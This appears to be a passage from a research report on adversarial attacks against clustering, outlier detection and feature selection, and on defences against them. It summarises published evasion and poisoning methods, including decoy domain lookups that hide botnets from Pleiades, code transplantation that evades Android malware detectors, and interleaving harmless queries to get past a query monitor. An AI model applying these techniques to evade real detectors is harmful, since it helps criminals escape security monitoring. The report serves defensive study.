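where μⱼ are the centres and m = Σ πⱼμⱼ is their weighted average. The worst place the adversary can move x to is x + (x − m)/(γ − 1), directly away from m. The algorithm alternates between computing the shares and moving the centres to the best positions for those shares. As γ grows, the adversary can afford less movement and the method turns into ordinary k-means.

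Suppose the centres are at 0 and 10 and γ is 3. A point at 2 belongs entirely to the first cluster, and its worst-case position is 3. A point at 4 has its worst case at the boundary, 5, and is assigned 0.8 to the first cluster and 0.2 to the second. All points between about 3.3 and 6.7 are shared between the clusters, so an operator can also use the shares to see which assignments are fragile.

Malik and colleagues tested how well several methods find outliers in images of handwritten digits and in word counts from conference papers. They counted an outlier as found if it was among the points furthest from their centres. The table gives the average share of outliers found.

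| Data | Clusters | k-means++ | Trimmed k-means++ | Distributionally robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 digits, 2.5% outliers | 10 | 46% | 96% | 100% |
| 1,000 digits, 5% outliers | 10 | 85% | 97% | 98% |
| 1,000 digits, 5% outliers | 20 | 67% | 98% | 89% |
| 800 word-count records, 5% outliers | 10 | 94% | 97% | 100% |
| 800 word-count records, 5% outliers | 20 | 70% | 88% | 100% |

The new method usually did best, but trimming beat it on the larger set of digits with 20 clusters. Unlike trimming, the new method doesn't require the number of outliers in advance. In another test, Malik and colleagues added noise to 40% of 2,000 clothing images from three classes. Their method averaged 84% accuracy, compared with 63% for k-means++, whose worst run reached 33%. The noise was random in every test, and they set γ by hand instead of deriving it from a known limit on the shift.

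For any finite r, a single point moved far enough falls outside this guarantee. Moving one of n points a distance D uses up D/√n of the radius, so r = 1 covers an attacker who may move one of 400 points by up to 20. The method's breakdown point is as low as that of ordinary k-means. A very distant point with no centre nearby would dominate the objective, so the method has to place a centre near it. Small targeted changes, such as those in spill-over attacks, can fit inside the ball, but the guarantee limits the average squared distance and doesn't ensure that any particular point stays in its cluster.

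### Inputs that react to the output

Many services cluster data as they arrive, without storing everything. An attacker who sees each result can use it to choose the next input. Results can also affect later inputs without an attacker, for example when a company opens temporary shops at the cluster centres and this changes where its customers go.

The usual way to save memory is to keep a coreset, a small weighted sample that gives nearly the same k-means objective values as the full data. If the algorithm publishes its coreset, an attacker who can delete points can delete exactly those points, and repeat this until the algorithm has revealed all its data. Methods that compress the data with random projections have a related problem, because an attacker can learn from the outputs which differences the projection hides.

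Guo, Jiang and colleagues (November 2026) gave an algorithm that withstands such an attacker in *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms for (k, z)-Clustering*. After every insertion or deletion, it reports centres for which the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre is at most 1 + ε times the minimum for the current data. With at least a fixed probability, this holds throughout the stream. Its memory use is proportional to kd, the number of values in k centres with d features, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on ε. The only earlier algorithm for this setting covered k-median, which adds up distances instead of their squares, and that algorithm's error grew with the number of features.

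One of its techniques divides past updates into a small number of intervals and estimates each one's contribution separately. Once an interval has ended, the attacker can no longer change the updates in it. Another technique averages so many random projections that the result is accurate for all possible inputs at once, so learning about the projections doesn't help the attacker. Guo and colleagues chose the research questions themselves, developed the technical results with OpenAI's GPT Astra, and verified the proofs.

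The algorithm saves memory but is slow, because it finds the centres by checking every possible set. Guo and colleagues also give a faster version, but only for k-median and with a looser guarantee.

The theorem covers attackers who see the algorithm's outputs but not its internal state. It guarantees a nearly optimal clustering of all the data, including the attacker's points. If someone adds a point at 1,000 to the earlier example, the best k-means solution merges the two real clusters, and the algorithm will return something close to that solution. The algorithm therefore prevents attacks that exploit the compression, but not ordinary poisoning.

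### Finding the right features despite corrupted rows

The 2008 robustness theorem for LASSO covers limited noise in each column. In *Robust High Dimensional Sparse Regression and Matching Pursuit*, Chen, Caramanis and Mannor (2013) study corrupted rows that may contain any values. They assume that there are also n uncorrupted rows, in which the outcome depends on k of p features, plus noise. They ask how many corrupted rows a method can tolerate and still select exactly those k features.

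A single corrupted row can make LASSO select the wrong features. The attacker writes a row with zeros for the relevant features, very large values for some irrelevant ones, and an outcome that fits those irrelevant features. Any model that uses only the relevant features then has a huge error on that row. Chen and colleagues prove that a broad class of methods fails in this way, including regressions designed to resist corrupted outcomes. Even an exhaustive search over all sets of rows and features can fail if there are enough corrupted rows, because those rows can fit the irrelevant features perfectly, while the uncorrupted rows contain noise.

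One feature-selection method scores each column separately. It multiplies each value in the column by the row's outcome, discards the products with the largest absolute values, adds up the rest, and keeps the k columns with the largest totals. The number of products discarded per column is set to an upper limit on the number of bad rows.

In ten clean rows, feature A always equals the outcome, which is 1 or −1, and feature B is unrelated to it. Multiplying each feature value by the outcome and summing the products gives 10 for A and 0 for B. An attacker adds a row with A = 0, B = 100 and an outcome of 1, which raises B's total to 100. Discarding the largest product in each column leaves 9 for A and 0 for B, so the method picks A.

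A more careful attacker would use modest values that survive the trimming. But any bad product that survives is no larger than the honest products discarded in its place, which limits how far each bad row can shift a total. With more relevant features, outcomes vary more and honest products get larger, which gives the attacker more room. The method therefore finds the right features as long as the fraction of bad rows is below roughly

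1 / (√k · log p)

up to a constant that the theorem doesn't specify and a factor for noise. The same limit applies if the attacker corrupts a few values in every column, even when this affects every row.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 1,600 honest rows, 4,000 features and k = 10, for which the formula gives about 4%. The method found more of the right features than LASSO or a regression built to resist corrupted outcomes, especially when there were many bad rows. Shrinking the largest values or deleting the rows that contained most of them hardly helped the other methods.

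The theorem assumes that the features are independent of each other, but word counts and PDF keywords are not. Even if they were, the theorem might not cover the attack by Xiao and colleagues on the PDF detector. For 30 selected features out of 114, the formula gives a limit of about 4% poisoned data, slightly less than the share that made LASSO's feature selection almost random.

*Robust Elastic Net Regression* (2015) applies the same trimming to the elastic net. Much stronger protection is possible if the attacker can change only the outcomes. *Compressed Sensing with Adversarial Sparse Noise via L1 Regression* (Karmalkar and Price, 2018) proves that, if the features follow a bell curve, minimising the sum of absolute rather than squared errors gives good estimates even when the attacker corrupts up to about 23.9% of the outcomes. This would protect against someone who mislabels files but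 can't alter their contents.

*High Dimensional Robust Sparse Regression* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2018) removed the dependence on k, the number of features that matter, for rows that the attacker can change completely. Its method tolerates a small constant fraction ε of such rows. It starts with all weights at zero. For each row, it computes the change in the weights that would reduce the row's error, then takes a robust average of these changes, updates the weights and keeps only the largest ones. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the error in the weights is at most proportional to σε, where σ is the size of the noise in the outcomes. If the features have an unknown but simple pattern of correlations, the error can grow to the order of σ√ε. With 5% of rows corrupted and σ = 1, these bounds are about 0.05 and 0.22, ignoring constants.

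The number of rows these methods need grows with k² instead of k. The guarantee bounds the error in the weights, so it doesn't protect a feature whose true weight is smaller than that error. An attacker who wants a malware detector to drop one weak but revealing feature may still succeed.

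## Do these methods fail for the same reasons as deep networks?

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, concluded that machine learning methods are in general vulnerable to black-box attacks "regardless of their structure", but they tested only classifiers trained on labelled data. Even if clustering and the other methods in this report are also vulnerable to such attacks, the causes can differ, and a defence against one cause may not address another.

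### Many small changes

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the problem to something deep networks have in common with much simpler models. Take a linear score w·x with d features. An attacker who may change each feature by at most ε raises the score most by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. The score then rises by

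ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = εmd

where m is the average size of a weight. If every weight is 1 or −1 and ε is 0.01, the rise is 0.1 with 10 features and 100 with 10,000. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move the second score by only about 1.

Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make them behave almost linearly so they are easier to train. On MNIST digits, they changed each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, which leaves the digits readable. A simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images, and a neural network misclassified 89.4%.

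A k-means model that assigns new inputs to the nearer of two centres is also a linear classifier, because the term ‖x‖² cancels out:

‖x − c₁‖² − ‖x − c₂‖² = 2x·(c₂ − c₁) + ‖c₁‖² − ‖c₂‖²

The argument therefore applies to evading k-means. Suppose the features vary independently within each cluster, each with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the cluster centres are 10 units apart, with the gap spread evenly over the features. An attacker has to move an input at one centre 5 units towards the other to change its cluster.

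| Features | Gap between centres in each feature | Change needed in each feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The model separates the clusters equally well in all three cases, but with 10,000 features the attacker has to change each one by only a twentieth of its normal variation. The straight-line distance to cover is 5 in every case, so extra features help the attacker only when the limit applies to the change in each feature.

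*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019) found the same pattern in deep networks. It proved that in many standard designs, before training, the sum of the absolute gradients grows in proportion to √d, so the change needed in each pixel shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, as in the table. In experiments, the effect persisted after training.

More features don't always make an attack easier. Copying each pixel of an image into a block of four quadruples the number of features, but the attacker still has to change each one by as much as before. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that a classifier is vulnerable when the boundary between classes lies close to the data, whatever the number of dimensions. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) also points to experiments in which linear classifiers were not vulnerable.

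### Geometry that applies to any model

Some explanations don't depend on the model. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a simple artificial dataset of points on two concentric spheres. They derived an upper limit on the average distance from a point to the nearest error, for a given error rate. The limit is the same for every classifier, and the networks they trained came close to it.

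Shafahi and colleagues proved a related result, which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, explain. Suppose all features lie between 0 and 1, and a classifier assigns less than half of the possible inputs to a class. A random member of that class is then either already misclassified or within a distance ε of an input with another label, with a probability of at least

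1 − U·e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density of the class. If the class is spread evenly over all possible inputs, U is 1, and the probability for ε = 1 is at least 99.3%. For an image with 784 pixels, the largest possible distance is 28, so 1 is a small move. The theorem would apply equally to a network, a nearest-neighbour classifier or a fixed k-means model.

But real images fill very little of the space of possible inputs. If a class used only half of each pixel's range, U would be at least 2⁷⁸⁴, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 13. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this by shrinking high-resolution images to several sizes. As the resolution rose, each class took up an exponentially smaller part of the space. Pal and colleagues had proved that robust classifiers can exist only if at least one class is this concentrated. The networks still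 became easier to attack at higher resolutions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the main cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

### Intrinsic dimension

A table can have many more columns than directions in which the data vary. Local intrinsic dimension measures the number of such directions near a point by how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If doubling a small radius around the point multiplies the number of neighbours by 2^ℓ, the intrinsic dimension there is ℓ. Points along a curve have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even if the table has 100 columns.

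A point's nearest neighbour is typically about 10% as far away as its hundredth-nearest when the intrinsic dimension ℓ is 2, and about 91% as far away when ℓ is 50. In high intrinsic dimension, all the neighbours are at similar distances, so a small move can change their order.

Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, turned this into a theorem about nearest neighbours. The attacker moves an input a fraction δ of the way towards its k-th nearest neighbour. In a large enough dataset, that neighbour is expected to become the nearest if δ is below one half and slightly above

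1 − (2k)^(−2/ℓ)

For the hundredth-nearest neighbour, this is 41% of the way when ℓ is 20, 19% when ℓ is 50 and 10% when ℓ is 100. To change a classifier's answer, the attacker must also choose a neighbour with a different label.

Amsaleg and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with up to a billion points and on three image datasets. The perturbation needed shrank as intrinsic dimension rose, but on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 it shrank more slowly than the formula predicts, because the theorem assumes far more data.

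*High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2020) extended the theory to search. To bring a stored item from k-th place to first, the attacker has to move it about 1 − (1/k)^(1/ℓ) of the distance to the query. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval* (Furon, 2020) showed that a move of this size doesn't always work. By Furon's formula, it brings an item in hundredth place to first only about 37% of the time. When ℓ is 50, the move for that item is 9% of the distance, and raising it to 14% would make success 95% likely.

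Furon's estimates of ℓ were often above 30 for ImageNet and CIFAR features from a deep network, but often below 5 for two sets of web-search data with 100 columns. At ℓ = 5, the attacker would have to move the hundredth item about 60% of the way to the query. Many tables of payments or sensor readings may also have a low intrinsic dimension, so this theory gives little reason to think they are easy to attack. Amsaleg and colleagues suggest the trend also holds for deep networks, but they proved it only for nearest neighbours.

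*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* describes a weakness of neural networks that distance-based methods don't have. Suppose one feature is zero in all the training data. A network starts with random weights, and training doesn't correct the weights on that feature, so an attacker can change the output by altering it. The paper proves that two-layer networks become more vulnerable when the inputs have more dimensions than the data use. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, changing the unused feature by h adds h² to the squared distance to every training point, so the order of the neighbours stays the same. K-means is protected for the same reason.

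### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks are vulnerable because they learn "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label but that a small change can reverse. To test this, they altered each training image slightly so that a network classified it as another class, then labelled it as that class. For example, an image that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They trained new networks on only these images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

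When Ilyas and colleagues chose the new classes at random, accuracy was 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 87.9% on a simplified version of ImageNet. The small changes must therefore have contained information useful for recognising real images. They add that their results don't rule out other causes.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features are also useful for learning without labels. They trained networks on images that contained only these features and compared the results with training on ordinary images. On Tiny-ImageNet, training with labels kept 65% of the usual accuracy, but contrastive learning kept only 7%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for a particular kind of training.

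This explanation should therefore apply mainly to methods that use labels. Feature selection usually uses them, and it chooses a word for a spam filter because the word predicts spam, no matter how easily a spammer can misspell it. K-means has no labels from which to learn which features are predictive.

Metric learning fits the explanation even more closely. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a classifier for two bell-shaped classes that gives more weight to features with less variance. If the features are uncorrelated, an attack raises the classifier's loss in proportion to

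Σ (Cvⱼ / (Cvⱼ − 1))² − d

where vⱼ is the variance of feature j and C is the price the attacker pays for moving an input. With C = 4 and two features of variance 1, this is 1.56. With variances of 1.5 and 0.5, it rises to 3.44. For a given total variance, the harm is smallest when all the variances are equal, because the classifier's distance then matches the attacker's. The heavily weighted coordinate in the earlier metric-learning example made attacks easier for the same reason.

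### Irrelevant features

Methods without labels can also rely on the wrong features. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied an outlier detector that compares the pixels of a product photo with those of normal photos. It found defects well, but its scores also depended on fine detail in the background. When the researchers resized the images with a method that smooths out such detail, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, and its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

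Summing absolute pixel differences instead of squared ones made the problem worse, and summing fourth powers reduced it. Higher powers give large differences, such as those caused by a visible defect, more weight relative to many small ones. PatchCore, which uses features from a deep network, also did worse on the smoothed images.

The resizing wasn't an attack, though someone could smooth an image on purpose. It also differs from what Ilyas and colleagues describe, because the background detail was unrelated to the defects. Kauffmann and colleagues blame the structure of the detector more than the data. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) had reached the same conclusion for several types of detector in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*.

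Kauffmann and colleagues found similar problems in networks trained without class labels. One such network rated two chest X-rays of Covid patients as similar because both had text printed on them. A classifier built on its features wrongly diagnosed Covid in 40% of the Covid-negative X-rays from one of the two data sources.

### Attacks that transfer

If different models make the same mistakes, they may have the same weakness. Papernot and colleagues trained five models on MNIST: a deep network, logistic regression (a linear classifier), a support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They built attacks on each model and tested them on all five and on their majority vote.

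Attacks built on logistic regression fooled the support vector machine on 91% of images, the decision tree on 87% and the majority vote on 44%. The decision tree was the easiest to fool, with error rates of 47% to 89% depending on which model the attack was built on. The deep network was the hardest, with error rates of 1% to 38%, and the nearest-neighbour classifier also resisted most attacks from other models. Attacks built on the tree are hard to compare with the rest because they changed the images much less.

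Ilyas and colleagues argue that attacks transfer because models trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the design was the same. Similarly, in clustering, the *Sonic* attacks transferred between algorithms that follow chains of neighbours but barely affected Ward's method. The attack on k-means++ that also fooled classifiers is less informative, because it moved images towards the average of another class.

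*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) compared tree models and deep networks on tabular data, with the same limit on changes to each input. The table gives the percentage of cases in the class of interest that each model recognised before and after an attack. Of the five conventional deep networks, STG was the most robust overall and TabNet the least.

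| Model | Loans | Web addresses | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| STG | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
| TabNet | 67.5 → 0.3 | 93.4 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 5.5 |

The tree models scored between the two networks on all three datasets, so the choice of network mattered more than whether the model was deep. But the attack was weaker against trees because it combined gradients with a trial-and-error search, and only the search works on a tree. On the loan data, an attack built on another network, VIME, cut the random forest's figure to 6.5%, compared with 27.5% for the direct attack. The direct attack had missed many changes that would have worked, which made the forest look more robust than it was.

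### What these causes leave out

None of this explains bridge points, which work because the clustering method gives individual points too much influence. A single point at 3.5 joined two clusters in one dimension, without any labels. LASSO and k-means have the same weakness, since one extreme row can make LASSO drop a feature and one distant point can capture a k-means centre. Statisticians were already measuring this weakness with breakdown points.

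Poisoning doesn't require high-dimensional data, but more dimensions can make it easier. For example, replacing the nearest old point protected a centroid detector less well when the data had many features.

Many of these methods also have hard thresholds. With ε = 2, DBSCAN can link two core points that are 1.99 apart but not two that are 2.01 apart, so a tiny change can merge two clusters. A deep classifier also switches labels abruptly, but its score usually changes smoothly, which gives an attacker a gradient to follow. Without a gradient, a weakness can be harder to find but still be there, as with the random forest.

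Mistakes are also harder to define in clustering. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues list three definitions of an adversarial example: an altered input whose output differs from the original's, is wrong for the altered input, or is wrong for the original input. The last two require a true label, which clustering doesn't have. A slightly altered photo of a cat still shows a cat, but if real customers filled the gap between two groups, merging the groups could be correct.

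The changes also differ in size. Attacks on images usually make changes too small to notice, but someone who adds rows to a large table may be able to give them almost any values, because nobody checks each row. Theorems about small changes to an input don't cover these added rows.

### One phenomenon or two?

Some theorems about adversarial vulnerability hold for any classifier, and simple models fail much as deep networks do, which suggests a shared cause. The argument against a shared cause is that the basic attacks on clustering and feature selection work in one or two dimensions and exploit weaknesses that robust statistics had already described. The first argument is strong for evasion and the second for poisoning, so the two mostly concern different attacks.

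| Method | Small changes add up | Learns fragile features from labels | One added point can change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | When a fixed model assigns new inputs | No | Yes |
| Outlier detection | Yes, with many features | Usually not | Sometimes, but often takes several |
| Feature selection | Can change which of two similar columns it keeps | Yes, if it uses labels | Yes |
| Nearest neighbours and learned distances | Yes, with many features | Yes, if labels shape the distance | Only for nearby inputs |

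Deep clustering and detectors such as PatchCore can have both kinds of weakness because they apply a clustering or distance rule to features from a network. The two weaknesses need different defences. Training on slightly altered inputs addresses small changes but not a distant point that captures a cluster centre. Trimming can remove that point but does little about a small change to every feature.

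The comparison by Djilani and colleagues covers only supervised models. The TANTRA study tested its traffic-timing attack against an isolation forest and deep detectors on the same data, but the detectors had different false alarm rates. Neither study can show whether deep networks are more fragile than clustering algorithms or classical outlier detectors under equal conditions.

A more direct test would repeat the experiment by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues with a fixed k-means model and a nearest-neighbour classifier, using the same images, resolutions and limits on the changes. If these models also became easier to attack as resolution rose, the geometry of the data would be the more likely cause. If they did not, the cause would more likely be the networks' design or training.

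## Could such attacks be carried out against working systems?

Few of the experiments so far involved a system that anyone relied on. The test on the Face++ photo service was an exception, and the attack on the malware-clustering tool Malheur used real software. But most researchers attacked their own copy of a method and had access to the data. A criminal usually sees neither the data nor the model, and has to create a real file, email or network connection rather than change a row of numbers.

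### From numbers back to files

A feature map φ turns an object z, such as a program, into features x = φ(z). Most attacks work on x and produce new values x′. The attacker then needs an object z′ with φ(z′) = x′ that still does its job. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, treat this inverse feature-mapping problem as the main obstacle to realistic attacks. Sometimes no such z′ exists. For example, an attack that changes two features separately can produce values that describe a network connection whose average packet is larger than its largest packet.

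Adding keywords to a PDF is easy by comparison. The detector that Xiao and colleagues attacked counts keywords, so an attacker can add five objects containing a keyword to raise its count by five, without changing the malicious part of the file.

Such attacks are much harder with Android apps, because adding a feature often means adding code, and that code brings other features with it. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. Suppose a detector adds up the weights of an app's features and flags any app with a total above 0. A malicious app scores 2, and the attacker wants to add a feature with a weight of −3. If the only working code with that feature also has features with weights of 1 and 0.5, the score falls to 0.5 instead of −1, and the detector still flags the app.

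The altered app also has to run as before, look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive any cleaning the defender does first. Some earlier attacks failed the last test because they only added entries to the list of permissions an app requests, and a defender can remove those the code never uses.

Pierazzi and colleagues met these conditions by transplanting code from other apps. In tests on a dataset of 170,000 apps, they evaded both the well-known malware classifier DREBIN and a version of it hardened against attack. Each altered app took a few minutes to make on average.

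The altered file often needs to match the planned feature changes only approximately. *PAD* (2023) describes a method by Šrndić and Laskov that carries the planned changes over to the file as closely as possible. The rebuilt files' features differ from the plan, but the files still got past malware scanners. An attacker can also avoid the mismatch by editing the program directly and keeping whatever changes lower its score. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) favours this approach for that reason.

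Clustering can add another difficulty. Spectral clustering gives each point coordinates that depend on everyone else's data, whereas an attacker can compute a PDF's keyword counts from the file alone.

### Hiding a botnet from a clustering algorithm

*Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering* (Chen, Monrose and colleagues, 2017) appears to contain the most realistic test of an attack on clustering. The target was Pleiades, a commercially deployed system that looks for botnets, which are networks of infected computers under one person's control. Many botnets generate long lists of domain names every day and try them until one works. Most of the names don't exist, so infected machines produce many failed lookups. Pleiades clusters the failed names by which machines looked them up, and a classifier then uses the spelling of the names in each cluster to identify the malware.

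Chen and colleagues attacked their own simplified version of Pleiades, using 12 days of real traffic from a telecommunications company. On an average day, 262,000 machines looked up 1.8 million nonexistent names. The researchers compared three attackers:

- With minimal knowledge, the attacker sees only the infected machines and public information.
- With moderate knowledge, the attacker also has a surrogate, in this case traffic from a university with 8,782 machines.
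- With perfect knowledge, the attacker has the telecommunications company's data.

All three attackers know the algorithm and its settings and can test clusters on the classifier or a copy of it, so even the "minimal" attacker knows a lot.

In the first attack, every infected machine looks up a decoy for each name it would normally try. The same machines look up both names, so the clustering groups the decoy with the real name. The minimal attacker made decoys from common English words, and the classifier labelled them harmless. The decoys poison the clustering, and the classifier then fails to recognise the botnet.

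The table gives the share of clusters that the classifier labelled correctly when the minimal attacker used one decoy per name. Community discovery looks for groups with many internal links and few links to the rest of the graph, and node2vec learns coordinates from random walks through the graph.

| Clustering method | Before | After | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | 99.6% | 0% | (used for retraining) |
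| Community discovery | 80% | 2% | 98% |
| node2vec | 89% | 0.8% | 98% |

Extra lookups could make a machine stand out, but the decoys barely changed the rank of the 91% of infected machines that already looked up more nonexistent names than 95% of the network. The other 9% rose from about the 70th percentile to the 89th on average. Flagging every machine above the 95th percentile would produce about 13,000 suspects a day.

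The last column of the table shows the first defence, retraining the classifier on clusters that contained decoys. It worked well against the same kind of decoy, even when there were twice as many. But it raised the false positive rate for one malware family from 0.3% to about 1.6%, and an attacker can switch to decoys that the classifier has not seen.

The second attack hides a botnet by making its pattern of lookups weaker. Spectral clustering keeps only the strongest patterns in the data, 35 of them in this case, and sweeps many small groups into one huge, useless cluster. The attacker therefore uses fewer names or has fewer machines look up each one. This makes the botnet harder to control, and Chen and colleagues measure that cost by the density

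D = (links between machines and names) / (machines × names)

where the bottom line always uses the original numbers. They tested a botnet of 10 machines and 618 names with a density of 0.48. If all ten machines looked up the same 380 names, the botnet escaped with a density of 3,800/6,180, or 0.61, so hiding cost nothing by this measure. An attacker with minimal knowledge who chose the numbers at random would have escaped 75% of the time.

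The defence is to keep more patterns:

| Patterns kept | Highest density that escapes | Smallest loss of density |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

With 200 patterns, the attacker has to give up 79% of the links. Chen and colleagues write that this loss rises with the number of patterns, but their figures show it falling again at 300. They report that the defence can reduce the random attacker's success rate to 25%. The test covered only one small botnet. Community discovery resisted this attack better, because each machine would have needed its own list of names, though its clusters were messier to begin with.

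### The steps before the attack

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that research on evasion skips most of what an attacker has to do. An attacker first has to learn about the system, which security specialists call reconnaissance, and defenders can notice and stop this. Papers usually skip this stage and assume the attacker already has the model or can query it without limit.

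Their main example is an attack on an outlier detector that looks for hospital staff opening records they have no reason to see. The attacker is a nurse or doctor who opens other records to disguise the improper access. The attack assumes access to the model, which a hospital's IT department would normally control. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that even the version with partial knowledge requires knowledge of about 24,700 of the 82,500 record accesses in a week, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140. The doctor's figure counts one access per patient and leaves out what the doctor sees colleagues do, but the gap is still very large. An IT employee could get the data, but might also be able to bypass the detector.

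Eykholt and colleagues also measured how easily the queries can be detected. They attacked an adversarially trained image classifier, adding a monitor that raised an alarm if a query closely resembled one of the last 50. An attack that used only the classifier's outputs always succeeded without the monitor, but in only 13 of 100 trials with it. Sending 35 rounds of harmless images between attack rounds raised this to 23, and longer gaps made the attack succeed almost every time. Monitoring therefore mostly slows attackers down rather than stopping them. It would be an obvious defence to try against the attack on deep clustering models, which sent at least half a million images.

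Many detectors never answer queries. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this point about network intrusion detectors and concludes that gradient attacks on them are not very practical. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) takes a similar view, especially of detectors that change over time. But evasion doesn't require gradients, and the TANTRA attack needed no queries either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could make random changes instead of using the gradient, and keep the best ones.

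The usual reply is that a defence must hold against every attack, while an attacker needs only one that works. Testing the worst case gives an upper bound on the damage, as Biggio and colleagues argued for clustering, and a defence that relies on secrecy fails when the secret leaks. Eykholt and colleagues answer that this standard is impossible to meet without a realistic limit on the attacker, and that it discourages useful partial defences. They counted 21 attack papers on evasion and four defence papers at two leading security conferences in 2023.

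Both sides have a point, because an upper bound shows how bad an attack could be but not how likely it is. The criticism is also weaker for poisoning. An attacker can upload apps to a market or send files to a honeypot without querying anything, and in the botnet test the attacker with the least knowledge did about as well as the one with all the data.

### What practitioners report

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders can access in their systems. Only 6.6% said outsiders could access their training data, though many others took some of their data from public sources, which an attacker could alter. About 35% worked on systems that met the conditions for black-box evasion, but only 4% worked on systems where outsiders could also access the model.

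Research often assumes that attackers have more access than this. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers that the survey used for comparison, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other three the attacker altered more. The bridge attack on handwritten digits needed only 0.2%, and the attack on LASSO's feature list needed under 5%. Most of the black-box evasion attacks with a stated query count needed 100 to 1,000 queries, a range that only 5% of respondents allowed. More respondents allowed no queries (37%) or any number of queries (16%).

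More than half of the respondents worked with between 10 and 1,000 features, fewer than in many research datasets. Attacks that combine many tiny changes would have fewer features to alter in such data, but adding a single bridge point would work just as well.

An earlier survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), asked 139 people about attacks that had actually happened. Of these, 17% said that someone or something had got around their AI system, but only five people described an attack on machine learning. Three described evasion, though two of these cases were errors by self-driving cars that may not have been caused deliberately. The other two described poisoning. One gave only a vague description, and the other reported that staff who feared losing their jobs to automation had sabotaged the labels they were paid to write. None of the five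 cases clearly involved clustering, outlier detection, feature selection or metric learning.

Respondents may also miss attacks or misdescribe them. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) and found that most lacked the tools to detect or respond to attacks on their models. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues found in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021) that practitioners often confused such attacks with ordinary security problems.

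### A thin public record

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples. They then examined phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords, from among 9,000 samples that a security company's deep learning detector could not classify confidently in July 2022. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the criminals had used old tricks such as blurred or cropped logos and misspelt words.

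These tricks are evasion in a broad sense, because they alter an input to get past a detector. But spammers and fraudsters have long tried to avoid filters, and there is no evidence that these criminals had studied the model. The table separates such cases from deliberate attacks on a learning system. Its first three entries come from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, as described by Eykholt and colleagues.

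| Case | What happened | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint spam filter | Researchers found its scores in email headers and built a surrogate | Evasion by researchers |
| Kaspersky malware detector | The company's own researchers built a surrogate from its answers | Evasion in a company test |
| Chinese tax fraud, 2018 | Criminals fed synthetic faces to a face recognition system | Real evasion, by brute force |
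| Phishing pages, 2022 | Criminals blurred logos and misspelt words | Ordinary avoidance of filters |
| Qakbot and Pykspa malware | The malware generated decoy domain names | Real decoys, purpose uncertain |

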